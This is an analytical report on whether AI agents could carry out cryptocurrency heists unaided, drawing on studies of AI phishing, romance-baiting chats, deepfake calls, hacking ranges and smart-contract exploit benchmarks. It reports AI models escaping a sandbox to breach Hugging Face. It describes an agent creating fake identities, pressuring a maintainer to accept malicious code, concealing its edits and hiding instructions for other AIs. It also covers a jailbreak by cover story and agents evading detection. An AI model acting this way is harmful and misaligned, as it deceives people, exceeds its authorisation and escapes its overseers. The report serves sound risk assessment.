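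The tie between AI and experts is only weak evidence that they are equally effective, because each group had only about 25 people and the true click rates could differ by as much as 25 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a different one for each person. Still, at four cents an email, the AI didn't need to beat the experts to be useful.

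Longer contact is a better test of whether AI agents can win a target's trust than getting someone to click a link, which takes a second and seems to risk little. Binance's Engineer B, for example, went through two interviews before running the fake assignment.

### A week of conversation

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, a scam in which somebody befriends a victim over weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake cryptocurrency investment. In the experiment, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two strangers for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants thought both strangers were human, but one was an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

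The AI agent and the human partner both followed a seven-day, text-only plan based on scammers' playbooks. The agent worked from a written backstory and daily summaries of earlier chats, and it could restart a conversation that had gone quiet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) installed it for the agent, and four (18%) did for the human.

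Participants also reported trusting the agent more than the other partner (p = 0.007, meaning a gap this large would be very unlikely if people trusted both equally). They sent the agent 70% to 80% of their messages, and several described it as a good listener.

The result for trust is stronger than the result for the app. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some participants may just have preferred the productivity app. The p-value for the app result also depends on how many participants said yes to both. If all four who said yes to the human also said yes to the agent, a difference this large would be fairly unlikely to arise by chance (p of about 0.03). If none of them did, it could easily arise by chance (p of about 0.18).

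The human partners were also beginners from a university, who had six hours of training and took part as one of their normal work duties, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent can beat a professional con artist. The agent did keep up a false identity for a week, though. Some participants doubted that their partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was. The agent once forgot a participant's name and another time introduced itself again, and people accepted its excuses.

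After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. They had apparently noticed some of the signs but explained them away until then. An engineer who wants a job also has a motive to explain away such signs, and would find it less odd that an interviewer knows a lot.

Getting an engineer's attention is a separate problem, because the participants had agreed to chat every day, whereas engineers can ignore a recruiter. Seven days is also short compared with the six months Drift's attackers spent on its contributors. An agent working from stored summaries should be able to continue for longer, but small contradictions could build up.

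Simulations can run for longer or on a much larger scale, but they provide less evidence about people. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026) analysed 18,648 scam conversations in which one language model played the scammer and another played the victim. Researchers can use these conversations to study the tactics models use, but not to establish how long a person would stay fooled.

### What professional scammers have automated

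Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside romance-baiting operations, many of whom were victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and winning their trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI daily, mostly to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies.

None of them reported an operation that had fully automated the weeks of trust-building. The main obstacle was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI. TraderTraitor probably has a stronger reason to automate, because few people can pose convincingly as technical interviewers and each successful deception is worth far more.

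The compounds hand each victim to a senior person when it is time to take the money, since a mistake then would waste weeks of work. At Binance, the equivalent step came when the interviewer told Engineer B to download the assignment. Attackers with a capable agent might still want a person to handle that step, even if the agent did all the talking before it.

AI companies may struggle to catch such conversations as they happen. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial safety filters, which caught none of them for the right reason. One of the same filters flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which, unlike friendly conversation, contain threats and demands for money. A fake recruiter's messages would probably look just as harmless as the romance-baiting ones, because a real recruiter could send nearly all of them.

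### Voice calls

Two studies of AI voices seem to contradict each other. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people listened to 16 short clips of scam calls, half of them in AI voices. They correctly judged whether the voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

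In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead tested nine systems that listen and reply in speech. They recorded people talking with the systems, and 397 judges listened to the recordings. The judges took the AI for a person between 7% and 31% of the time, depending on the system. They recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

The results probably differ because Bhatti's voices read a prepared script, while Li's systems had to respond to whatever the other person said. Bhatti's script lasted 10 to 15 seconds and included "ums" and pauses. Li's systems did nearly as well as humans at staying coherent and remembering the conversation, but their rhythm and emotion sounded wrong. Slow replies can't explain this, because Li's team evened out the pauses before anyone judged the recordings.

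A job interview is closer to Li's test, though an engineer on a call wouldn't be trying to detect a machine, as the judges were. Li and colleagues had collected these judgments by September 2025, so the systems they tested are old by AI standards. A caller also doesn't always have to sound perfect. Bhatti and colleagues cite experiments in which ViKing, an automated phone-scam system, got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates.

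### Live video calls

The best evidence on video comes from *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (Barrington, Bohacek and Farid, 2026). In that study, 200 people had video calls with AI agents that had a synthetic face and voice and were instructed to pass as human. The participants did not know beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. Afterwards, 80.5% said they had realised within 10 seconds, another 13% said within 30 seconds, and 1% said they never realised.

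These figures may overstate how quickly people noticed. The researchers asked them how long it took to realise they were talking to an AI, which gave away the answer, and the WhatsApp experiment shows how obvious an AI can seem in hindsight. But the agents also had measurable faults. They took 3.79 seconds to reply on average, compared with about a quarter of a second in ordinary English conversation, and two switched language mid-call. An engineer might blame a bad connection for one slow reply, but probably not for an hour of slow replies.

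The agents used stock faces and, in some cases, small or older models, so a determined attacker could do better. Barrington and colleagues expect agents to become more realistic quickly. Already in their study, 4% of participants had not noticed after five minutes. If an attacker held 50 such calls, each with an independent 4% chance of going unnoticed for five minutes, the chance that at least one would is 87%. But dozens of people would then know that somebody had staged a fake interview, and any one of them could warn the others.

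A face swap avoids most of these problems because a person still handles the conversation. The software shows someone else's face making that person's movements. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known case in which a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call with a fake chief financial officer. Face swaps are a real threat, but of the three levels of AI involvement, they belong to AI assisting a person.

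Firc and colleagues also tested a defence that asks the person on camera to make random movements, such as turning their head. They recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with swapped faces. When people sat still, the detection software gave a fake session a more suspicious score than a genuine one 88% of the time. When they moved, this rose to 99%. The full system let through two of the 72 fakes and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Only six people took part, and some movements helped less against one of the two face-swap tools, so the system would need regular retesting.

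This defence works better for a bank checking a new customer than for a job candidate, who doesn't have the software and may not want to ask a chief executive to turn sideways. It also detects only false faces. *North Korea used LinkedIn, fake job interviews to trick Binance engineer* (Roberts, 2026) explains that the supposed chief executive in Engineer B's interview represented a company that did not exist. The attackers therefore had no real person to imitate, and someone using their own face would have passed any deepfake test.

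### How the experiments compare with the heists

No experiment has tested the whole deception, so each part has to be judged separately. The last column covers an AI agent with no person standing in for it.

| What the heists needed | Closest experiment | Can an AI agent do it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding people and writing to them | Heiding's emails | Shown, at least for getting a click |
| Weeks of written contact | Gressel's seven-day chats | Shown for one week; plausible for months |
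| A consistent identity across platforms | None of the whole identity | Plausible |
| Technical conversation with a specialist | None as part of a deception | Plausible in writing |
| Several interview rounds | None | Plausible in writing; not shown by voice or video |
| A live call with a supposed chief executive | Barrington's video calls | Not shown |
| A meeting in person | None | Not shown |

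AI agents could plausibly present a consistent identity because AI can produce most of the material for one, including photos and videos like those on the fake HR representative's social media account. Recorded video is much easier to fake than a live call because the attacker can discard bad attempts. *Avatar V* (2026) presents a system for generating videos of people talking. Annotators compared each AI video with a real one and picked the real one 77.8% of the time. Someone looking through a recruiter's account has no real video to compare with and usually isn't looking for a fake.

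The best evidence on technical conversation is still the North Korean IT workers' use of Claude, which is indirect. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) also cites work by Jones and Bergen in which language models passed for human in extended written conversations under controlled conditions. Nobody seems to have tested whether a wallet engineer would find an AI interviewer convincing for an hour.

Agents' weakness in live video matters less than the table suggests, because some thefts apparently didn't need a call. The published accounts of the DMM Bitcoin and Radiant Capital thefts mention only messages and a malicious link or file. Current agents look much closer to copying these two approaches than to copying the interviews at Binance. An attacker who can choose the target can also drop anyone who insists on a call.

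### Would trained engineers be harder to fool?

These experiments may not show how security-trained engineers guarding billions of dollars would respond. The participants were mostly students, university contacts and paid volunteers, and they had nothing to lose by saying yes. Installing a harmless app for a friendly stranger is a much smaller step than running a stranger's program on a work computer.

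There is some evidence that experience with AI helps. In Li's study, the judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar. Training may help less. Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, asked 110 people to spot deepfakes among 40 recorded videos. They got 63.3% right at first and 68% on the same videos after corrective feedback. New videos would presumably have been harder.

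Real thefts also show that expertise isn't enough to protect a target. The engineers at Sky Mavis, Ginco and Binance worked in an industry that North Korean hackers were known to target. According to Roberts, Binance had flagged earlier attempts to reach its staff through LinkedIn. It also bans employees from having LinkedIn profiles unless their jobs involve dealing with the public. The company declined to say whether Engineer B had broken this rule.

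But people carried out those deceptions, perhaps with some help from AI. They show that a skilled attacker can fool a wary engineer, but not that an AI agent is skilled enough. The objection therefore remains, and only testing an agent on unsuspecting engineers would answer it. A company could run such a test on its own staff if they had given general consent beforehand, much as many companies already send fake phishing emails.

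An agent can also talk to many people at once. Suppose it has a one in 1,000 chance of getting any particular engineer to run a program. If it approaches 2,000 engineers, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 86%. A human team could hardly give 2,000 people weeks of personal attention.

That advantage is smaller for a record heist, because few people have useful access to billions of dollars. If an exchange and its suppliers employ 50 such people, the same agent has about a 5% chance of fooling at least one of them. The attempts also wouldn't be independent, since a single report could alert the whole company. Scale helps most when the attacker will accept any victim, so such an agent is more likely to be used first for mid-sized thefts from smaller companies.

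### What still needs a body or a verified identity

An AI agent can't attend a conference, so it would have needed people to meet Drift's contributors on its behalf. It may also have to get past identity checks when it opens accounts on recruitment platforms or social media. These checks can require an official document, a live face scan or both.

Scammers already pay to get around both limits. One person trafficked into a scam compound told Gressel and colleagues that workers registered accounts with purchased identities, and the researchers put the price at $70 to $100 each. For occasional video calls, some operations used a face swap or briefly brought in someone to play the part. An agent with money could in principle pay for the same things.

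Hiring someone to play a chief executive for an hour wouldn't be very difficult. The actor might believe the job was a training exercise or a promotional video, and the agent could supply answers during the call. But the actor would be standing in for the AI, so the heist would not count as unaided. The actor could also become suspicious, or recognise the story in the news and go to the police.

Hiring people for an operation like the one against Drift is much harder. They would have to discuss trading strategies in person, remember what they had told each contributor, and keep coming back for months. An actor with a script couldn't do this, and anyone who knew enough to do it well would probably work out what the meetings were for. That person could then refuse, demand a share or take the money.

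## Can AI agents break into a company and reach its critical systems?

AI agents can already break into some companies and move through their networks with little or no human help. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-secured simulated company network in all 12 of its attempts, and other agents have broken into real companies. It is much less clear whether an agent could reach the signing service of a closely monitored exchange, because nobody was defending the simulated network during those attempts.

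These abilities correspond to the second and third stages of a heist, gaining initial access and moving through the network. They could also make the first stage unnecessary, because an agent that gets in through a software flaw doesn't have to fool an engineer and can avoid live video calls, which agents handle badly.

### How researchers test hacking skills

In a capture-the-flag test, an AI model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tasks into four levels of difficulty, and the hardest level usually requires a person with at least ten years' experience. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos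 Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

These tests cover one skill at a time, but an intruder has to combine dozens of steps. Cyber ranges test whether an agent can do that. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts with access to the network and needs 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

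AISI reports both how many attempts reach the end and how many steps the agent completes on average. The steps that give control of the most important systems tend to come last, so an agent that completes 22 of the 32 steps (69%) has done less than 69% of the damage.

The score also depends on the budget. AISI allowed each attempt on The Last Ones up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. That many tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so an attacker who spent more would probably get further than the scores suggest.

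### Progress on simulated networks

| Model | Range | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never finished; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 |
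| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never finished |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Solved all 12 runs |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial control systems.

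AISI then built harder ranges. It spent five months on Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many of the practices that security experts recommend, unlike The Last Ones, which has weak defences. The designers left no deliberate way in, so the models had to find unplanned routes, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains.

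In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At that median cost, an attacker could attack 1,000 companies once each for $168,000, a price that would not deter even a fairly small criminal group.

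Twelve successes out of 12 is a small sample, but it makes a success rate below about 78% on this range unlikely. A setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), so its times may somewhat overstate its speed.

The most surprising result is the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. The Decoder reported in mid-2026 that Sol had the best score on The Last Ones, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. But Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while Astra solved it in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer.

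AISI also estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model stops completing it reliably. Under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. In February 2026, AISI had estimated that the length of task models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then beat that trend. Six tasks are too few to establish the new trend, and both models were near the limit of what the test could measure.

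### Tests on real software

A simulated network contains only what its designers put there. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, therefore also uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
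| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that Irregular's difficulty labels don't match what is difficult for the model. It failed most of the medium and hard challenges and every elite one. These failures make it look weaker than the Zero Energy result does, but an attacker can pick whichever of a company's many programs is breakable.

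OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyber-security, a level no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also gave GPT-6.2 Astra this rating, and AISI thinks its own results support both ratings.

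Anthropic's strongest models are harder to compare because Anthropic's tests differ from Irregular's, and AISI has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, reports that the model matched or beat Mythos 5 across the company's cyber tests and did far better than Claude Opus 5 on almost all of them.

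AISI has also used models to look for weaknesses in a shared cloud system. One model, at a cost of less than £150, found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The route required five steps, and AISI thinks a routine review would probably have missed it. The Binance attackers likewise had to turn Engineer B's ordinary access into more powerful access.

### Intrusions in which AI did most of the work

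The first well-known case predates these models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work independently. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the operation, and the law firm Paul Weiss summarises it.

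That percentage measures the amount of work, not its importance. The group got past Claude's safety training by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Without that deception, Claude might have refused. By the definitions used here, the agent was working under human direction, even though people did only a small part of the work.

Later cases seem to have needed less human direction. Google's researchers concluded that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI attack (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). But people still launched the system for their own purposes, so "fully automated" doesn't necessarily mean without human help.

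AI agents have also worked about as fast on a real network as they do in tests. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an attacker whose agents helped breach a large company's network in under ten hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) compares this to weeks of ordinary intrusion work. Ten hours is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's times on the Zero Energy range, which is some evidence that attack times on the range are realistic.

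Several countries have reported such attacks. Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks involving AI agents in November 2026. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These figures don't give a reliable success rate, because victims are more likely to notice and report an attack that works. Fadilpašić's *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans before accessing files* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent scanned a company in Spain for weaknesses and then accessed its files and data. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes a campaign that divided the work among dozens of agents.

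Two other cases are closer to the cryptocurrency thefts. Perplexity, an AI search company, blocked an autonomous agent seeking credentials for its AWS account. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that related attacks did obtain cloud credentials from two other companies. The hackers who robbed Bybit spent 13 days inside the AWS account of its supplier Safe before altering Safe's web page, so an agent that gets into the right supplier's cloud account has completed an important part of such a heist.

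CERT-In warned that attackers assisted by AI had triggered unauthorised payments in India by abusing business processes that companies already trusted, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). The Binance thieves abused the signing service in a similar way. The term "AI-assisted" doesn't specify how much of the Indian attacks people carried out.

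### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any attacker telling them to. The models escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the outside world, and compromised part of Hugging Face's live systems. They carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

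OpenAI learned of the breach only a week later (Fortune, 2026), then paused training new models for two weeks to improve its safeguards. OpenAI admitted in a technical report that it had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. Sol never solved the Zero Energy range, so a model that fails on a hard range may still be able to harm real companies. Some companies are much easier to break into than the range, and the unreleased model may also have done the hardest parts of the breach.

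Other developers had similar incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing credentials left exposed. A company guarding billions of dollars should leave fewer credentials exposed, but an engineer's laptop at Binance held a token that could be used to put software on the company's servers.

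These incidents resemble a rogue AI attack more closely than any criminal case does. Nobody seems to have chosen Hugging Face as a target or directed the attack. But OpenAI had given the models a task and computers to run on, and the models weren't trying to steal money or survive on their own.

### Software supply chains and developers' AI tools

AISI also had an incident that same month, the clearest example of an AI attempting a supply-chain attack. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models made 122 attempts at hacking challenges with internet access. In ten of those runs, agents acted against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation.

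In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

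Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It was trying to complete its challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible, but agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI is unsure whether the agent understood throughout that the people were real.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unauthorised actions, and took such actions in about 21% of its 43 attempts. That rate overstates how often it would do this independently, because one agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and reused. But such cooperation would be useful to a rogue AI, since one copy could continue an attack after somebody shut down another.

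The agent also tried to get people's AI coding tools to run malicious code, and hid instructions for other AI systems to read and follow. Developers' AI tools are attractive targets because they read large amounts of text from strangers and can often run programs with the developer's permissions. A badly protected tool could treat a line of text asking for a password as a command, even if an engineer might dismiss it, so an attacker may not need to fool the engineer.

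Engineers' enthusiasm for these tools gives attackers another opening, as it may have done with Engineer A's tampered download at Binance. There is no public evidence that AI helped tamper with that download or with Safe's web page. People appear to have done both without AI, while AISI's agent has tried this kind of tampering but not yet succeeded.

The agent failed because people, including the maintainer, were careful. One member of the public suspected the code and opened it in an isolated environment, much as Japan's authorities advise engineers to do with coding tests. AISI warns that several cases were close, because no technical barrier would have reliably stopped a more capable agent. Large projects can require approval from several established maintainers, but much widely used software depends on one or two volunteers.

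### Would an agent go unnoticed?

The heist attackers had to avoid detection for weeks. AISI's early ranges did not test this, because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had much better security controls but still had no security team watching.

Real attacks suggest that agents are easy to detect. Google found that the tools in the fully automated attack were fast but not stealthy, and left obvious traces. Perplexity caught the agent that was trying to get its credentials. AISI's own monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute shut the agents down within about an hour.

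But that alert came three days after the unauthorised behaviour began, at an institute that specialises in testing dangerous AI. OpenAI took longer to find out what its models had done. Neither had monitoring built to catch this behaviour as it happened, and many ordinary companies don't either. Tests that don't penalise agents for conspicuous activity may also understate how well agents could avoid detection, because the agents have little reason to try.

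More importantly, a fast agent may not have to stay hidden for weeks. The table uses invented detection rates to show how speed can make up for being easier to detect. The eight weeks come from the Security Alliance's estimate for Binance, and the 15.4 hours from GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy.

| Attacker | Chance of detection | Time inside | Chance of staying unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
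| Quiet human team | 2% a day | 8 weeks | 32% |
| Noisy agent | 40% a day | 15.4 hours | 72% |
| Noisy agent that must wait two more days | 40% a day | 2.6 days | 26% |
| Noisy agent, company with fast detection | 40% an hour | 15.4 hours | Under 0.1% |

With these numbers, the agent is 20 times as likely to be caught on any given day but still more than twice as likely to finish unnoticed. It loses this advantage if it has to wait for people, as the Bybit attackers had to wait for the signers to start a transfer, or if the company can spot an intruder within an hour or two and cut off access. An alert left unread over a weekend is therefore of little use against agents, and detection speed matters much more than it does against patient human teams.

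### Finding the way to a signing service

An exchange's signing service is usually private software, so an agent can't have studied it beforehand. The KelpDAO thieves needed 17 days inside LayerZero's cloud systems to take over the critical computers.

Agents have shown some of the skills this requires. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI's engineers also found the five-step route through the cloud system hard to anticipate. An agent can read internal documents and code far faster than a person, so it might cut much of those 17 days to hours.

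A range is still easier than a real exchange in two ways. The agent knows what it has to reach, whereas an intruder in an exchange has to work out which of hundreds of systems can move money. AISI also gave the model 12 attempts, each on a fresh network, but a mistake on a real signing service may alert the company, which can then change its credentials and move its funds. No published test has put an agent inside a realistic copy of an exchange with a security team on duty, although AISI plans ranges with live monitoring and response. An exchange could commission such a test on its own systems.

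### Who can use the most capable models

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so ordinary customers could not expect the same results. OpenAI also explained before releasing GPT-6 Astra that only a group of testers would initially have access to its most advanced cyber abilities. These restrictions can fail. The Chinese group fooled Claude with a cover story, and one extortion group stole a victim's access to an AI service. The restrictions also may not apply inside the companies that build the models, where a rogue AI might first appear.

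Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews sceptics' arguments that the danger has been exaggerated, including that Mythos was not unique because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks. By late September, software companies were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. The cases from November and December weaken the sceptics' case but do not refute it, because they include only a handful of confirmed intrusions. The Zero Energy results worried the NCSC enough that it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) and told organisations to reassess their defences.

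The restrictions on the best models may partly explain why attacks have not risen more. If so, that protection is temporary, because attackers can run open-weight models privately and remove their safeguards. AISI found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in hacking ability. A full attempt on a range cost an estimated $46 with one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro.

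OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If the same gap holds, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. This could take longer, because AISI measured the gap using models from before the large jumps of 2026. Open-weight developers may not be able to repeat those jumps as quickly.

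## Can AI agents work out how to make a wallet or smart contract release funds?

AI agents can often work out how to rob a smart contract by reading its code, usually for a few dollars per attempt. It is much less clear whether they could steal from a company like Binance or Bybit, where the thieves misused valid approvals. The main tests of AI agents on blockchains measure only whether they can exploit a contract's code.

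### Code flaws and misused approvals

A thief who exploits a flaw in a smart contract needs no key, password or approval, because anyone can send the contract a request. When thieves misuse an approval, the code works as intended but lets them take the funds.

Flaws in contract code cause many incidents, but not most of them. The security firm SlowMist counted 56 such thefts in 2025, or 30.5% of the total, according to FinanceFeeds' *Overflow Error Blamed for Massive $26M Truebit Smart Contract Exploit*.

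Researchers sometimes don't distinguish between the two kinds of theft. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025), a study of how well AI models write attacks on smart contracts, opens with the Bybit theft as an example, although Sygnia found no flaw in Safe's contracts.

The tests leave out misused approvals by design. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built a test called SCONE-bench and excluded thefts that relied on deceiving people or stealing private keys, because their agent could do neither.

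### How researchers test agents on smart contracts

Blockchains are unusually good for this kind of test because they publicly record each contract's code and past balances. Researchers pick a contract that thieves have robbed and make a private copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the theft, so no real money moves during the test. The agent studies the contract, writes an attack, tries it on the copy and revises it if it fails. A program then checks whether the agent ended up with more money on the copy.

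*AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation* (Gervais and Zhou, 2025) tested an agent called A1 on 36 past thefts. A1 ran twice with each of six models, with up to five turns per run. It succeeded on 26 of the 36 thefts with at least one model. On a standard set of 27 thefts, A1 succeeded on 17 (63%), compared with 10 for an older automated tool.

SCONE-bench, published in December 2025, is much larger, with 405 contracts that thieves robbed between 2020 and 2025. Xiao and colleagues gave ten models up to eight tries at each. Because a model may have read about a well-known theft during training, they also reported results for 34 thefts from after the models' training data ended. Over a year, the share of those recent thefts that the best agents could repeat rose from 2% to 56%.

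EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, tests whether agents can find flaws in smart contracts, repair them or use them to drain a contract. The flaws are mostly ones that human auditors had found. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71% on draining contracts, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier. That part had only 24 tasks at launch, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*, so each task was worth about four percentage points. OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the test's "high-severity" flaws could not be exploited.

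### The newest results

Three later studies tested newer models or newer thefts. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) used 22 thefts that took place after every model's release. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Mythos Preview on an updated SCONE-bench. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) told agents which part of each contract had the flaw, so its exploit test covers only the last step of the work. It scores agents by the average share of the original thief's profit that they took.

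| Test | Cases | Were the flaws already known? | Result | Simulated takings | Cost per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1, July 2025 | 36 | Yes | 26 robbed by at least one model | $9.33m | $0.03 to $3.59, depending on the model |
| SCONE-bench, December 2025 | 405 | Yes | 207 robbed by at least one model | $550.1m | Not given |
| SCONE-bench, recent thefts only | 34 | Yes, but not when training data ended | 19 robbed by at least one model | $4.6m | Not given |
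| SCONE-bench, search for new flaws | 2,849 | No | 2 flaws found | $3,694 | $1.22 |
| EVMbench, February 2026 | 24 | Yes | 71% for the best agent | Not measured | Not given |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 | Yes, but not when the models came out | None robbed | $0 | Not given |
| SCONE-bench update, May 2026 | 12 | Yes, but not when training data ended | 12 robbed by Mythos Preview | $35m | Not given |
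| CyberChainBench, June 2026 | 200 | Yes, and agents were told where | 43.7% for the best agent | $57.4m | $2.39 |

The results from March and May seem to contradict each other. In Peng's test, five agents each attempted all 22 thefts, and all 110 attempts failed, though the best agent identified 65% of the flaws. Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 of its cases.

Mythos Preview is a stronger model, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before Peng's test, had already succeeded on 13 of 20 recent thefts in SCONE-bench. The set-up probably matters a lot. SCONE-bench gives the agent the contract's code and balances, eight tries, and a starting balance of a million units of the blockchain's currency. Peng's agents had to look up the contract's state and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, without hints.

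Peng's conditions are closer to those a lone real attacker would face. But attackers can automate this preparation with tools they only have to build once. Peng and colleagues also note that human hints raised one agent's EVMbench score from 65.2% to 95.7%, which suggests that some human direction makes an agent considerably more dangerous. One of the three researchers works for BlockSec, a firm that sells security reviews, and Anthropic tested its own model in May, so both sides have some interest in the answer.

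The best open-weight models aren't far behind. In CyberChainBench, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36.6% and took $44.7 million, at 37 cents per case. The newest of these results are from June 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 came out, so they probably understate what the strongest models can now do.

### What a search for unknown flaws earned

An attacker earns nothing from a contract that has already been robbed, so the search for new flaws is the best guide to how much an attacker could earn. Xiao and colleagues started with 9.4 million contracts deployed on one blockchain over six months. They kept the 2,849 that issued a standard type of token, had public code and recent trading, and had at least $1,000 available for trading.

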